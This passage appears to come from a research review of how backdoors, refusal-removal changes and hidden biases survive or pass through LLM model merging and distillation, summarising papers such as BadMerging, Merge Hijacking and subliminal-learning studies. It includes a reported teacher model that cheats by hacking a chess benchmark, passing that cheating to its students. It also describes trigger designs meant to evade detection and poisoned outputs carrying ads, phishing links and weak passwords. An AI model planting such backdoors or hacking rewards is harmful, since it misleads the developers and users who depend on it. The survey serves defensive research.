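BadMerging's vectors were unusually alike, with cosine similarities of 0.60 to 0.72 across three datasets. The range was 0.39 to 0.47 between ordinary backdoors' vectors and 0.54 to 0.56 between clean task vectors for the same task. Pawlak and colleagues attribute BadMerging's high similarity to the way its triggers exploit weaknesses already in the base model.

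Subtracting a backdoor vector weakens the attack it represents. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't compute its vector, but a similar vector may partly substitute for it. Pawlak and colleagues therefore have the defender plant a simple backdoor, compute its vector and subtract that from the merged model.

The experiments tested the defence on merges of ten models for the same task, each with a weight of 0.1. The table gives the attack success rates on two image datasets. The strengthened version of BadMerging keeps only the weight changes that are consistent across several versions of the backdoor.

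| Attack and dataset | No defence | After subtracting a simple backdoor | After subtracting a different one |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadMerging, CIFAR100 | 27.3% | 20.7% | 16.6% |
| BadMerging, ImageNet100 | 84.0% | 66.8% | 65.3% |
| Strengthened version, CIFAR100 | 97.2% | 94.7% | 89.2% |
| Strengthened version, ImageNet100 | 99.99% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

The defence lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point against the original attack, but it was far from fully effective. Some of the improvement on CIFAR100 may be due to chance, because the attack's success rate without the defence had a standard deviation of 12 points between runs. The defence did almost nothing against the strengthened attack on ImageNet100.

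In the same ten-model merges, an ordinary backdoor had success rates of only 0.2% and 0.3%. The strengthening method raised these rates to 12% and 29%. A backdoor can therefore survive dilution even when its trigger does not exploit a weakness in the base model, but only if an attacker designs it to.

### Backdoors that were hardly diluted

The results in *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (2024) seem to contradict the general pattern. Yang, Tang and colleagues used ten existing methods to merge six CLIP models for different tasks. Two of the models had backdoors planted with an attack that was not designed for merging. In the model for classifying satellite images, the backdoor's success rate started at 100% and never fell below 91%. In the other backdoored model, which classified aerial scenes, it ranged from 25% to 99% depending on the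 method.

The trigger itself probably explains part of this. Clean models gave the attacker's answer on 24% of triggered satellite images and 42% of triggered aerial scenes. They classified 99% and 95% of normal images in these tasks correctly, so ordinary mistakes cannot explain those rates. The trigger must have caused some of these answers in clean models, much as BadMerging's triggers do, and merging would not dilute that effect.

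Yang and colleagues also report that backdoors spread to tasks whose models were clean. In the clearest case, a model that reads house numbers gave the attacker's answer on 36% of triggered images before the merge and 73% after plain averaging. However, averaging reduced its accuracy on normal images from 96% to 66%, so some of the increase may reflect a worse model. With a merging method that kept accuracy at 92%, the model gave the attacker's answer on only 38% of triggered images.

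The defence is meant to find the weights responsible for a backdoor when the trigger is unknown. It searches for a small change to the input images that misleads the merged model, identifies the weights most sensitive to this change, and resets them to their base-model values. It is also meant to preserve the weights that the merged tasks need.

The average attack success rate on the two backdoored tasks was 71% with the most accurate existing method and 64% with the defence. Average accuracy over all six tasks fell by less than one point. When four of the merged models had backdoors, the defence lowered the average success rate on their tasks from 45% to 34%. These gains are modest, and the satellite backdoor still worked 86% of the time when two models had backdoors.

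Adding a clean model for each compromised task was more effective. With these extra models and the defence, triggered images produced the attacker's answer 24.5% of the time on average over all six tasks, about the same as for separate clean models (24.8%). Plain averaging with the same extra models gave 29.5%. This agrees with the idea behind *Here's a Free Lunch*, but the approach requires a clean model for every task that an attacker might have compromised.

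### Harm that appears only after a merge

The attacks above all put a complete backdoor in at least one model. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, instead took a change that makes a model stop refusing harmful requests and split it between two models. The attacker chooses the two parts so that each has little effect on refusals by itself, but merging the models produces the whole change. The merged model complies with harmful requests without any trigger, so this is not a backdoor in the usual sense.

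The experiments used 520 harmful requests to test pairs of models from three families. Each pair had one safety-trained chat model and one model trained to follow instructions. The table gives the share of requests that produced a harmful answer.

| Family | Original models alone | Original models merged | Altered models alone | Altered models merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 3.1% and 8.1% | 1.9% | 26.3% and 29.0% | 71.9% |
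| Llama 3 | 1.0% and 1.9% | 3.1% | 23.3% and 3.1% | 81.0% |
| Mistral | 25.0% and 21.9% | 24.0% | 23.1% and 26.2% | 85.4% |

Li, Zhang and colleagues describe the altered models as about as safe as the originals when used alone. This is fair for the Mistral models, but three of the four altered Llama models gave harmful answers far more often than the originals. The alterations also lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 5 to 16 percentage points. A careful user could notice either change by comparing the altered models with the originals.

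The harm was greatest when the merge weighted the two models similarly. The merged Mistral model gave harmful answers to 85% of requests with a 60:40 split, but to 47% with a 90:10 split. Scaling down both models' changes also weakened the attack. With the changes scaled to 40% of full strength, the merged Llama 3 model answered only 20% of the harmful requests. Where the paper does not specify the merge settings, its results come from the settings that produced the most harm, so the highest figures show what the attack can do under favourable conditions.

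They also tried a merging method designed to preserve safety, which gave almost all the weight to one of the two models. They count this as a failure of the defence because the result was no longer a real merge. But such lopsided weighting would also keep the two parts of the attack from combining.

The attacker's main difficulty is getting someone to merge the two altered models. A person who chose only one would get only part of the harmful change. The attack is therefore less likely to affect a random merge than Merge Hijacking, which needs only one malicious model.

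### Which results apply to published merges

The experiments differed in several ways that affect how much of a backdoor survives. The table compares those that planted a complete backdoor.

| Experiment | Models merged | Attacker's weight | Attack success after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues, ordinary backdoors in BERT models for film reviews | 2 | 1/2 | 24–99.5%, depending on the partner and trigger |
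| The same | 6 | 1/6 | 4–48% |
| Arora and colleagues, two instruction-following models | 2 | 1/2 | 2% and 18% |
| Yuan and colleagues, ordinary backdoor in language models | 3 | About 1/3 | 0% |
| Yuan and colleagues, Merge Hijacking | 3 | About 1/3 | 89–100% |
| Zhang, Chi and colleagues, ordinary backdoors in image models | 6 | Often 0.3 | 0–28% |
| Zhang, Chi and colleagues, BadMerging | 6 | Often 0.3 | 97–100% |
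| Pawlak and colleagues, BadMerging | 10 | 0.1 | 27% and 84% |
| Yang and colleagues, backdoors not built for merging | 6, two backdoored | Varied | 25–100% |

Li, Zhang and colleagues describe merging two models as the dominant practice. If so, a typical published merge keeps about half of the attacker's change, which is more than most of these experiments kept. The fall from 100% to 0% in a merge of three models may therefore not happen in a merge of two. The closest evidence for ordinary backdoors comes from the two instruction-following models, whose backdoors nearly disappeared at a weight of one half. But these were only two models, each merged with one partner, and the BERT tests showed that the choice of partner can matter a lot.

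The use of LoRA may also have made ordinary backdoors look weaker than they are. Yuan and colleagues planted theirs with LoRA, and the earlier Llama experiments found that LoRA backdoors survived later fine-tuning less well than those planted by training all the weights. *LoBAM* reports a similar weakness in merges. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) tests its merging defence against both BadMerging with full fine-tuning and LoBAM with LoRA, to represent attackers with different resources. Even with full fine-tuning, though, most of the ordinary backdoors in image models did not survive merging.

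Most of the tests required only a label or a very short answer, while people usually merge language models to write longer text. Merge Hijacking became less effective as its payload grew longer. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the short answers in their training tasks, which taught the merged model to stop early. A chat model wouldn't have learned to do this, so a long payload might survive better in one. None of these experiments tested a payload that has to adapt to the conversation, or an agent that carries out commands.

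The results for purpose-built attacks seem more likely to apply in practice than the reassuring results for ordinary ones. Merge Hijacking worked in merges with public models trained by others, on mathematics and programming as well as classification, and without the attacker knowing the merging method. Its success rates of 77% to 97% in those tests are good evidence that one malicious model can compromise a real merge. The rates may differ for larger models, since the language models in these tests had about 7 or 8 billion parameters.

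These experiments leave backdoors in the common base model largely untested. Arora and colleagues merged a model built on a version of BERT compromised using Kurita and colleagues' method with other models, and this neutralised the backdoor. But the other models were built on the clean version of BERT, so the merge could dilute the attacker's changes to the base. Merging models that all descend from the same compromised base would not dilute those changes.

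## Distillation experiments: do triggers pass from teacher to student?

Unlike merging, distillation does not copy any of the attacker's weight changes, so a student can acquire a backdoor only from its teacher's outputs. De Muri and colleagues tested whether students acquire backdoors this way when the user distils on clean, public data.

### Six ordinary backdoors

The teachers were six backdoored versions of Llama 2 from earlier research, each with a trigger that made it comply with harmful requests. Each teacher was distilled into a clean Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, using logit distillation on the prompts in Alpaca, a dataset of 52,000 instructions. Teachers and students then answered 300 harmful requests, with and without the trigger. The table gives the share of requests they complied with.

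| Trigger | Teacher, with trigger | Teacher, without | Student, with trigger | Student, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rare word | 23.3% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Any one of several words | 10.3% | 5.0% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Several words together | 36.7% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| A phrase stating the year | 21.0% | 4.7% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| A topic | 19.3% | 3.3% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| A word planted through preference data | 93.3% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 1.3% |

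No student complied with more than 6% of triggered requests. The trigger raised compliance by at most three percentage points, which is about twice the standard error for 300 prompts. With six comparisons, one gap of that size is weak evidence that anything passed to the student.

Five of the teachers had rather weak backdoors, so their students had little backdoor behaviour to learn. The sixth is a better test because its backdoor worked on 93.3% of requests. Its student complied with only 2.0%.

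De Muri and colleagues attribute the failures to the choice of trigger words, which occur in at most about 1% of Alpaca's instructions. As a result, the students almost never saw how their teachers reacted to the trigger during distillation.

### Triggers made of common words

An attacker who expects distillation can choose a trigger that has more effect on the teacher's outputs during distillation. De Muri and colleagues built such a trigger from several words that are individually common in the distillation data but rarely occur in the same prompt. The teacher produces the payload only when all the words are present, but each word alone makes the payload slightly more likely, and the student is trained on thousands of prompts that contain one of them.

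An invented example shows how these slight effects could add up. Suppose the payload's score starts 8 points below the normal answer's, and each of three trigger words raises it by 3. With one trigger word in the prompt, the payload has a probability of 0.7%, so the teacher almost always answers normally. With all three, the payload is one point ahead and its probability is 73%. A student that learns each word's effect separately would also reach 73% on the full trigger, even if it never saw the three words together. Real networks may not add up effects this neatly. The example also shows why the teacher's probabilities matter, because they include the rise to 0.7% on every prompt with one trigger word, while only about one in 150 sampled answers to those prompts would contain the payload.

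To test the explanation, the researchers removed every Alpaca example that contained any of the trigger words, then gradually put them back. The backdoor passed to the student more strongly as they restored more of these examples, and most of the effect came from examples with exactly one trigger word. The full trigger did occur in 128 Alpaca examples. But backdoors also passed to students with two other datasets, even though the triggers designed for those datasets never occurred in them in full.

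Most of these tests used Llama 3.1 8B as the teacher and Llama 3.2 3B as the student. The two payloads were complying with harmful requests and answering in French. The backdoored teachers scored 65% to 66% on a general knowledge test, compared with 68% for the original model. On a truthfulness test, scores for the teachers with the harmful payload fell from 55% to between 45% and 47%, a drop that a careful user might notice.

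### When the user picks an unexpected dataset

The attacker has to guess which data the user will distil on. The table shows the results for a trigger designed for Alpaca when the user distils on either Alpaca or other data.

| Distillation data | Harmful compliance, with trigger | Without trigger | Student of a clean teacher | French, with trigger | French, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 23.9% | 1.9% | 10% | 62.8% | 1.9% |
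| Real chatbot conversations | 7.8% | 2.2% | 9% | 13.4% | 3.5% |
| Programming | 8.9% | 2.3% | 9% | 50.2% | 1.9% |
| Mathematics | 24.0% | 15.8% | 20% | 10.6% | 0.2% |

The French backdoor passed to the student on every dataset, though much less often on conversations and mathematics. De Muri and colleagues attribute the transfer to ordinary English words that the datasets share. One of the three trigger words occurs in only 7 of the 25,000 mathematics examples, which fits the weak result there. Triggers designed for mathematics, whose vocabulary is more specialised, did not work well on other datasets.

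The harmful payload seems less threatening when the backdoored students are compared with students of a clean teacher. On conversations and programming, the backdoored students complied with requests containing the trigger no more often than the clean teacher's students complied with requests without it. The trigger had a measurable effect there mainly because the backdoored teachers had trained on many refusals, which made their students unusually safe when the trigger was absent.

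Designing the trigger for several datasets can help the attacker. When the attacker designed it for the Alpaca, conversation and programming datasets together, students distilled on conversations complied with 59.9% of requests with the trigger and 6.4% of requests without it. Adding more datasets can also weaken the backdoor. The French backdoor's success rate on Alpaca fell from 62.8% to 12.9% when the attacker designed the trigger for all four datasets.

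The user's training settings also affected how often the harmful payload succeeded. With Alpaca as both the expected and the actual dataset, the success rate ranged from 11% to 79%. The 79% came from a learning rate that did obvious damage, cutting the student's general knowledge score from 60% to 38%. But one LoRA run reached 48% while the score fell only to 58%, so a user could double the backdoor's success rate without noticing a problem.

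Triggers can pass between models from different families. A Mistral student of a Llama 2 teacher answered 68.6% of triggered prompts in French, compared with 3.3% of other prompts. In theory, shared starting weights help a behaviour pass through unrelated data, but this student could learn the behaviour more directly because its training prompts contained parts of the trigger.

The control is needed to distinguish a backdoor from a general loss of safety. With the harmful payload, the Mistral student from the same pair complied with 20.7% of triggered requests and 21.1% of untriggered ones, so it had become less safe but had no measurable backdoor. A Qwen student complied with 63.3% of triggered requests and 45.3% of untriggered ones, so most of its high success rate came from a general loss of safety.

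### Learning from text or from probabilities

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, compared text and logit distillation directly. They backdoored one Qwen and one Gemma teacher to refuse ordinary requests when a trigger appeared. Each teacher had two students, one the same size and one smaller. Some students trained on the teacher's answers to 3,000 ordinary questions, and others on 3,000 number sequences the teacher wrote. Both methods used the same text for each kind of data.

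The table shows the share of triggered prompts that each model refused. The trigger used several common words, following the method of De Muri and colleagues.

| Student | Before distillation | Numbers, text only | Numbers, logits | Ordinary answers, text only | Ordinary answers, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.7B | 0.0% | 0.5% | 9.0% | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen 0.6B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.5% | 0.0% | 19.0% |
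| Gemma 4B | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma 2B | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 56.5% |

The teachers refused 99% to 100% of triggered prompts. Text distillation barely changed the students' refusal rates, while training on the teachers' logits for ordinary answers passed on much of the behaviour. Most settings had only one training run, so the exact figures may be unreliable, but the gap between the methods is too large and consistent to be due to chance in one run.

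The text may still have carried some trace of the backdoor. The researchers measured the probability each student assigned to the exact refusal sentence after a trigger. In the larger Qwen student, the typical probability per token rose from 0.7% to 11% after text distillation on ordinary answers, and to 35% with logits. They did not report this measure for a student of a clean teacher, so some of the rise could come from training on any set of answers.

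De Muri and colleagues found that six backdoors failed to pass from teacher to student, even though the students learned from logits, which carry more information than text. Mansurov and colleagues mistakenly describe these as failures of text distillation, which makes the earlier result seem weaker than it is.

The results differed for knowledge of test questions. The researchers trained other teachers on questions from two multiple-choice science tests and distilled them in the same ways, keeping the questions out of the distillation data. On one test, the smaller Qwen student's score rose from 50.0% to 57.3% after training on the teacher's ordinary answers, and to 56.3% after training on its number sequences. When the teacher had not seen the test questions, the student scored 49.2% and 47.4% respectively. On the other test, training on the text of ordinary answers and training on their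 logits each gave an average gain of 4.8 points, but that test has only 198 questions, so single results are noisy. The Gemma students gained almost nothing on the first test.

The suggested explanation is that learning the test material changes a teacher's output on many kinds of prompt, so even sampled text carries some trace of it. A backdoor changes the output mainly when the trigger is present. This is plausible, and it means we can infer little about whether backdoors pass through text from evidence that knowledge or general traits do.

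### The trigger or any odd string?

Mansurov and colleagues also tried three rare triggers (a made-up word and two numbers). After logit distillation on ordinary answers, the student models refused between 6.5% and 46% of triggered prompts. This seems to contradict the finding that rare triggers do not pass to students.

The payload may explain part of the difference. A student trained on ordinary questions has many chances to learn a slight tendency to refuse, but few to learn to comply with harmful requests. The teachers' backdoors were also stronger than five of the six in the Llama 2 experiment.

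These students may instead have learned to distrust strange prompts. Between a fifth and a third of the larger Qwen student's refusals cited the inserted string as the problem, for instance because it was not a valid part of a database query. The original model answered nearly all of these prompts, so distillation changed the behaviour. But the researchers did not test whether the students would also refuse prompts containing other meaningless strings.

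In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) included that control. They planted refusal backdoors with a rare two-letter trigger in Qwen, Llama and Gemma teachers, and also tested six other two-letter strings. Some Qwen teachers refused 99% of prompts that ended in one of the wrong strings, so they had learned something closer to "refuse after an odd ending" than to "refuse after the trigger". When none of the distillation prompts contained the trigger, students in all three families produced the planted refusal no more often after the trigger than after the other strings.

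The two experiments' results may be more consistent than they seem. Sumit and colleagues counted only refusals in the planted wording. By that standard, every student that Mansurov and colleagues trained also had a 0% success rate, because those students worded their refusals differently. Counting reworded refusals and also testing other odd strings would show whether logits can transmit a rare trigger or only a general tendency to refuse odd strings.

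### How much text would be enough?

Three thousand examples are few for distillation. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (*Beyond Owls*, 2026) used far more and found that a backdoor can pass from teacher to student through text that contains neither the trigger nor the payload. Their Qwen teacher answered in French when the prompt included a woman's name, and the students trained only on number sequences that the teacher wrote.

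When trained on about 90,000 sequences and the teacher's probabilities, the students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name, with rates from 15.0% to 38.8% across training runs. They never did so on prompts with a man's name or no name. Names absent from the teacher's training data still triggered French 20.2% of the time.

Text alone also worked, but it took 4.5 million sequences, 50 times as many. The student first answered in French after about 3.4 million training examples. Its success rate peaked at 17.0% and was 8.5% at the last checkpoint. The need for more data fits the theory, but the comparison isn't exact because the researchers created the teacher for the text experiment differently, by adding a fixed vector to its internal activity.

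This result qualifies the near-zero rates for text distillation, because a small dataset may contain too little information. However, the conditions favoured transfer more than those in most pipelines do. Teacher and student started from the same base model, which should in theory help. In the logit experiment, Dubiński and colleagues also kept only the half of the sequences most characteristic of the teacher and trained only the attention layers, a restriction they describe as unrealistic. They present their findings as proof that such transfer is possible and do not estimate how likely it is in commercial training.

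### When the trigger is in the prompts

Distillation prompts often come from outside sources, so an attacker might insert the trigger into some of them. Sumit and colleagues tested this by adding the trigger to 150 of 3,000 prompts, either at the end or at a random point between words. The table shows how often the teachers and their logit-distilled students gave the planted refusal after the trigger and after the other strings.

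| Family and position | Teacher, trigger | Teacher, other strings | Student, trigger | Student, other strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random | 96% | 51% | 16% | 19% |
| Qwen, end | 100% | 99% | 95% | 44% |
| Llama, random | 100% | 38% | 47% | 28% |
| Llama, end | 100% | 71% | 97% | 6% |
| Gemma, random | 100% | 14% | 79% | 26% |
| Gemma, end | 100% | 13% | 97% | 17% |

A trigger at the end of the prompt passed to the students almost completely. A student's backdoor could be more precise than its teacher's. With Llama, refusals after the wrong strings fell from 71% in the teacher to 6% in the student. Triggers placed at random transferred less well, perhaps because each example showed the trigger in a different context.

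In this setting, training on the teacher's text alone was often enough to pass the trigger to the student. With the trigger at the end of the prompt, Qwen students trained this way refused 62% of triggered prompts, compared with 95% for students trained by logit distillation.

Sumit and colleagues also trained students without a teacher, using the same prompts but with human answers to the normal ones and the planted refusal for the 150 triggered ones. Llama and Gemma students refused about 87% to 93% of prompts with the trigger at the end, so the poisoned examples were enough to teach them the backdoor. Qwen students, the smallest of the three, refused only about 10%. The text-only Qwen students had the same refusals in their data but refused more often, so the difference must have come from the teacher's normal answers. The researchers suggest that a student can fit text from its own model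 family more easily than human writing, which leaves it more capacity to learn the few poisoned examples.

The Qwen students did not learn the backdoor with 60 triggered prompts instead of 150. The dataset stayed the same size, so the test cannot show whether the number or the share of triggered prompts matters. If the number matters most, as it did when Souly and colleagues poisoned pretraining data, 150 triggered prompts could be enough even in a much larger dataset.

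A test that reveals a teacher's backdoor can miss the backdoor in its student. Gemma teachers that had learned the trigger at the end of prompts also refused 44% to 89% of prompts with the trigger in the middle. Their students refused only 10% to 14% of prompts with the trigger in the middle, but 85% to 88% of those with it at the end.

A student can acquire a backdoor from poisoned distillation data even when its teacher is clean. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (2025), the attacker adds triggered images that the clean teacher already misclassifies in the way the attacker wants, and the student learns to associate the trigger with the wrong answer. The attack remained effective when 10% of the distillation data was poisoned.

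### Attackers who rehearse the distillation

The attacker can also train a practice student and use it to improve the backdoor before publishing the teacher. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024) did this for text classifiers in *Transferring Backdoors between Large Language Models by Knowledge Distillation*. Their method searches for trigger words that still work on the practice student after it has learned from the teacher on clean data.

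Cheng and colleagues tested the method on five tasks, including judging reviews and detecting fake news. Attack success rates in the final students ranged from 60% to 99.8%. In a comparison on product reviews, the success rate of ordinary triggers fell from 100% in the teacher to below 20% in the students. But the attack assumes the user distils on the dataset the attacker expected. It is also unclear how much of the success came from the teacher's backdoor, because Cheng and colleagues report that their triggers worked even on students of a clean teacher. A word that already suggests a positive review can mislead a classifier without any backdoor.

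Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Taught Well Learned Ill*, made a backdoor that is inactive in the teacher but becomes active in the student, even when the user distils the teacher on clean images. They call this a distillation-conditional backdoor and tested it on image classifiers. While training the teacher, the attacker repeatedly simulates distillation and adjusts the teacher so that it classifies triggered images correctly but the simulated student misclassifies them.

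| Image dataset | Trigger success in the teacher | Trigger success in the students |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 1.5% | 77–99.9% |
| Part of ImageNet (50 classes) | 2.1% | 53–92% |

The students had three different designs and learned through three kinds of distillation, and the attacker did not need to know either the design or the kind of distillation in advance. In a simpler attack, the attacker built a lasting backdoor and then trained the teacher to hide it. Its success rate never exceeded 46% in the ImageNet students.

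The attack depended on the choice of trigger. The attacker starts with a faint pattern that already tends to mislead both a clean teacher and its student. With a plain white patch instead, the success rate in students was at most about 2%. With the faint pattern but no practice student, it ranged from 5% to 84%. One possible explanation is that the attacker trains the teacher to resist a pattern that misleads many networks, and the student doesn't learn this resistance because it sees only clean images. The practice student then makes the effect more reliable.

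Two standard detection methods found no sign of the backdoor in the teacher, as expected, since the teacher does not misbehave when it sees the trigger. Chen and colleagues therefore advise users to test the student itself, even if the teacher has passed every check. The closest parallel in language models is the work of Gloaguen and colleagues, whose models behaved normally until someone fine-tuned them. Image triggers can change every pixel slightly, and text has no equivalent, so the success rates for image classifiers may not carry over to chatbots.

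### What the distillation method tells a user

A user who writes the prompts and trains the student only on the teacher's text has the best protection against an ordinary backdoor. The trigger is unlikely to appear in the prompts, and the text contains little information about how the teacher would respond to it. This protection is weaker when the student shares the teacher's base model and trains on millions of examples.

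If the prompts come from public sources, text distillation can pass on a backdoor in almost the same way as poisoned fine-tuning, but the payload is then in the text, where the user can look for it. An unexpected command or a sudden change of language is fairly easy to find in a dataset, while a planted refusal can look like ordinary caution.

Logit distillation removes this advantage. A trigger made of common words can pass through answers that all look normal, so reading the dataset or searching it for harmful text will not reveal the problem.

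The choice of method depends largely on access to the teacher. If a company's interface returns only text, outsiders can use only text distillation. If the weights are published, anyone can compute the probabilities, and De Muri and colleagues describe logit distillation as the default for such models. Users are therefore most exposed to a backdoored teacher when they download it from an unknown publisher and distil it on a well-known dataset, because the attacker can prepare for both choices.

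Large developers use both methods. Mansurov and colleagues mention DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 as examples of distillation. DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen and Llama models on reasoning text that R1 generated. Google trained Gemma 3 on a larger model's token probabilities, and the smaller Qwen3 models learned from both text and probabilities. Each developer used its own model as the teacher, so an outside attacker would first have to compromise that model or the prompts.

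## Distillation experiments: traits and biases without a trigger

Unlike a backdoor, a general preference or bias can affect everything a teacher model writes, at least slightly. Researchers have passed such traits to student models through text alone, sometimes text with no visible connection to the trait.

### Preferences hidden in numbers

Cloud and colleagues found that a student model can acquire a teacher model's traits from data that appears unrelated to them, an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher to love owls and had it continue short sequences of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers, then fine-tuned a student from the same base model on the rest. The student never saw the instruction but still acquired the preference for owls. Traits also passed to students through computer code and written reasoning, and misaligned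 behaviour could pass in the same way.

How much of a trait passes to the student depends heavily on how the student is trained. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that had been told to love cats. The student named cats as its favourite animal 3% of the time after full fine-tuning and 87% of the time after training with the most restricted form of LoRA. They picked the learning rate that gave the strongest effect for each method, so 87% is nearer to a maximum than to a typical result.

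Feng and colleagues found that neither LoRA nor an adaptive optimiser is necessary if the student sees enough different examples, although earlier results had pointed to both. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly. Repeating 10,000 sequences 40 times was much less effective for the less restricted LoRA students. The researchers suggest that a student with few examples and many adjustable weights can memorise each example, while a restricted student or one with more data has to find a simple change that fits them all, which may be a liking for cats.

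Dubiński and colleagues tested a more dangerous trait, cheating. Their teacher cheated in nearly every game of a chess benchmark that a model can win only by hacking the game. Three students were trained to match the teacher's probabilities on 100,000 number sequences. They then tried to cheat in 58.3% of games on average, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students of an unaltered teacher, or of teachers altered in random ways, cheated in at most 7.3% of games, so training on numbers does not by itself cause cheating.

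A skill also passed from teacher to student through text alone. A teacher trained to count letters answered 11,000 unrelated instructions, and a student trained on those answers improved at letter counting from 27.3% to 44.1%. A control student trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions scored 26.6%.

These results depend on a shared base model. In the original experiments, a preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński and colleagues trained Nemotron, a model from another family, on the letter-counting teacher's answers. It scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. Direct training raised Nemotron's score to 80.9%, so the model could learn the task. Feng and colleagues, however, found weak transfer of preferences between different base models.

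### How numbers can carry a preference

Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025) proposed in *It's Owl in the Numbers* that certain words and numbers are linked inside a model, so that making "owl" more likely also makes particular numbers more likely. A student that sees more of those numbers would become more likely to say "owl". But when Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026) removed the linked numbers from the training data in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, students still picked up the teacher's preference. They traced the signal to a few positions in the text where teachers with different preferences would have written different tokens.

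Blank and colleagues argue that this shows where the signal is but not how it changes the student. They explain this change with a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to a model's internal activity to shift its behaviour. They computed one for each teacher by subtracting the model's average activity under a neutral instruction from its average under the instruction to love an animal. In their account, the instruction acts much like this vector, and a student trained on the teacher's text learns a similar vector.

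They tested the account on both teacher and student:

| Model | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Kept the instruction but removed the vector | Almost no preference passed to students |
| Teacher | Removed the instruction but added the vector | The preference passed to students |
| Student | Reversed the change along its learned vector | More than half of the preference disappeared |
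| Original model | Added the student's learned vector | The preference appeared without any training |

The account also predicts which preferences will pass to students. Across 16 animals, preferences whose vectors had more effect on the original model generally passed more strongly (correlation 0.75). Four animals' vectors had no effect, and none of those preferences passed. To explain why the base model matters, Blank and colleagues tested whether each model's vectors helped it predict number sequences. The vectors helped a model predict its own numbers, but an OLMo model's vectors made it worse at predicting a Qwen teacher's numbers.

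A single vector doesn't seem to explain everything that can pass from teacher to student. Dubiński and colleagues trained a vector directly on letter counting and reached 48.8% accuracy, while their best student reached 59.8%. On texts with more occurrences of a letter than the teacher had seen in training, accuracy was 11.1% for the student and 0% for the vector. The test was fairly narrow, because they added the vector at only one layer and one position in the prompt, but it suggests that a single vector explains the transfer of simple preferences better than the transfer of skills.

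### When the student learns a different trait

Most of these experiments checked only whether students acquired the teacher's own trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, also measured how much related traits changed. For a teacher with trait z and a possible answer z′, such as two colours, they calculated

SL(z, z′) = average of log(p_after(z′) / p_before(z′)),

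where p_before and p_after are the probabilities that the student gives the answer z′ before and after training, averaged over questions such as "What's your favorite color?"

The experiments tested 30 traits in each of 30 settings. In 75.3% of the 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own trait. The teacher's trait came first in about 25% of cases, compared with the roughly 3% expected by chance with 30 possible answers. The gains also clustered among similar traits. In 56.4% of cases, at least one answer from the same group as the teacher's trait, such as another shade of the same hue, gained more than the trait itself.

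When a teacher preferred vermilion, its student shifted much more towards scarlet and red than towards vermilion itself. Relative to a control student, its log-probability rose by 0.16 for vermilion, 6.21 for scarlet and 10.89 for red, which multiplies the probabilities by about 1.2, 500 and 54,000. All four reds in the experiment had gained about equally after 50 training steps, but red and scarlet then gained more than the other two. Even a developer who knew the teacher's preference would have concluded that almost nothing had transferred if they tested the student only for vermilion.

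Zhao and Zhong used only students that shared the teacher's base model. Their results also suggest that an attacker has limited control over what a student learns from numbers, since the student may learn a related but more common trait instead of the intended one.

### Biases written into the text

An attacker has more control when the teacher's answers openly contain the bias. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who can add a few examples to the teacher's fine-tuning data but controls nothing else. The examples were useful answers that also advertised a fictional company. In one version, the attacker wanted the teacher to advertise only when summarising product reviews, and 25 poisoned examples among 10,000 were enough. In the other, the attacker wanted it to advertise everywhere and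 used 50.

The researchers then trained students on 5,000 of the teacher's answers. The table shows how often each model advertised when summarising reviews in the first version and, for the second, on tasks that neither model was trained on.

| Teacher and student | Teacher, reviews | Student, reviews | Teacher, new tasks | Student, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 9B to Gemma 2B | 69.4% | 76.9% | 5.6% | 33.4% |
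| Qwen 14B to Qwen 7B | 93.2% | 95.6% | 1.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen 14B to Gemma 2B | 93.2% | 97.2% | 1.6% | 46.8% |
| Gemma 9B to Qwen 7B | 55.6% | 74.6% | 4.4% | 44.8% |

The bias transferred as easily between model families as within them, because an advertisement has the same meaning whichever model is trained on it. Logit distillation raised the bias rates by at most four points over text distillation, so the text alone transferred most of the bias.

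Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues emphasise that students were more biased than their teachers. For the Gemma pair's reviews, the gap of 7.5 points is smaller than the variation between training runs. The gap on new tasks is much larger and more convincing. It probably arises because the teacher was trained on 50 advertisements and the student on roughly 3,500, spread across ten tasks. The student's number is higher because about 69% of the teacher's answers to the distillation prompts contained an advertisement.

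The same method worked for potentially more harmful payloads. In one test, 82.8% of the teacher's review summaries and 92.2% of the student's contained a phishing link. In another, 75.8% of the teacher's password generators and 88.5% of the student's had a weakness that makes the passwords guessable. However, the attacker needed sample prompts similar to those the user would later use for distillation.

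### Biases hidden in reasoning

Many developers train models on public collections of worked problems that include a long chain of reasoning for each answer. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) altered the reasoning in 10 of 1,000 examples from such a collection but left the questions and correct final answers unchanged. They then trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters on all 1,000 examples.

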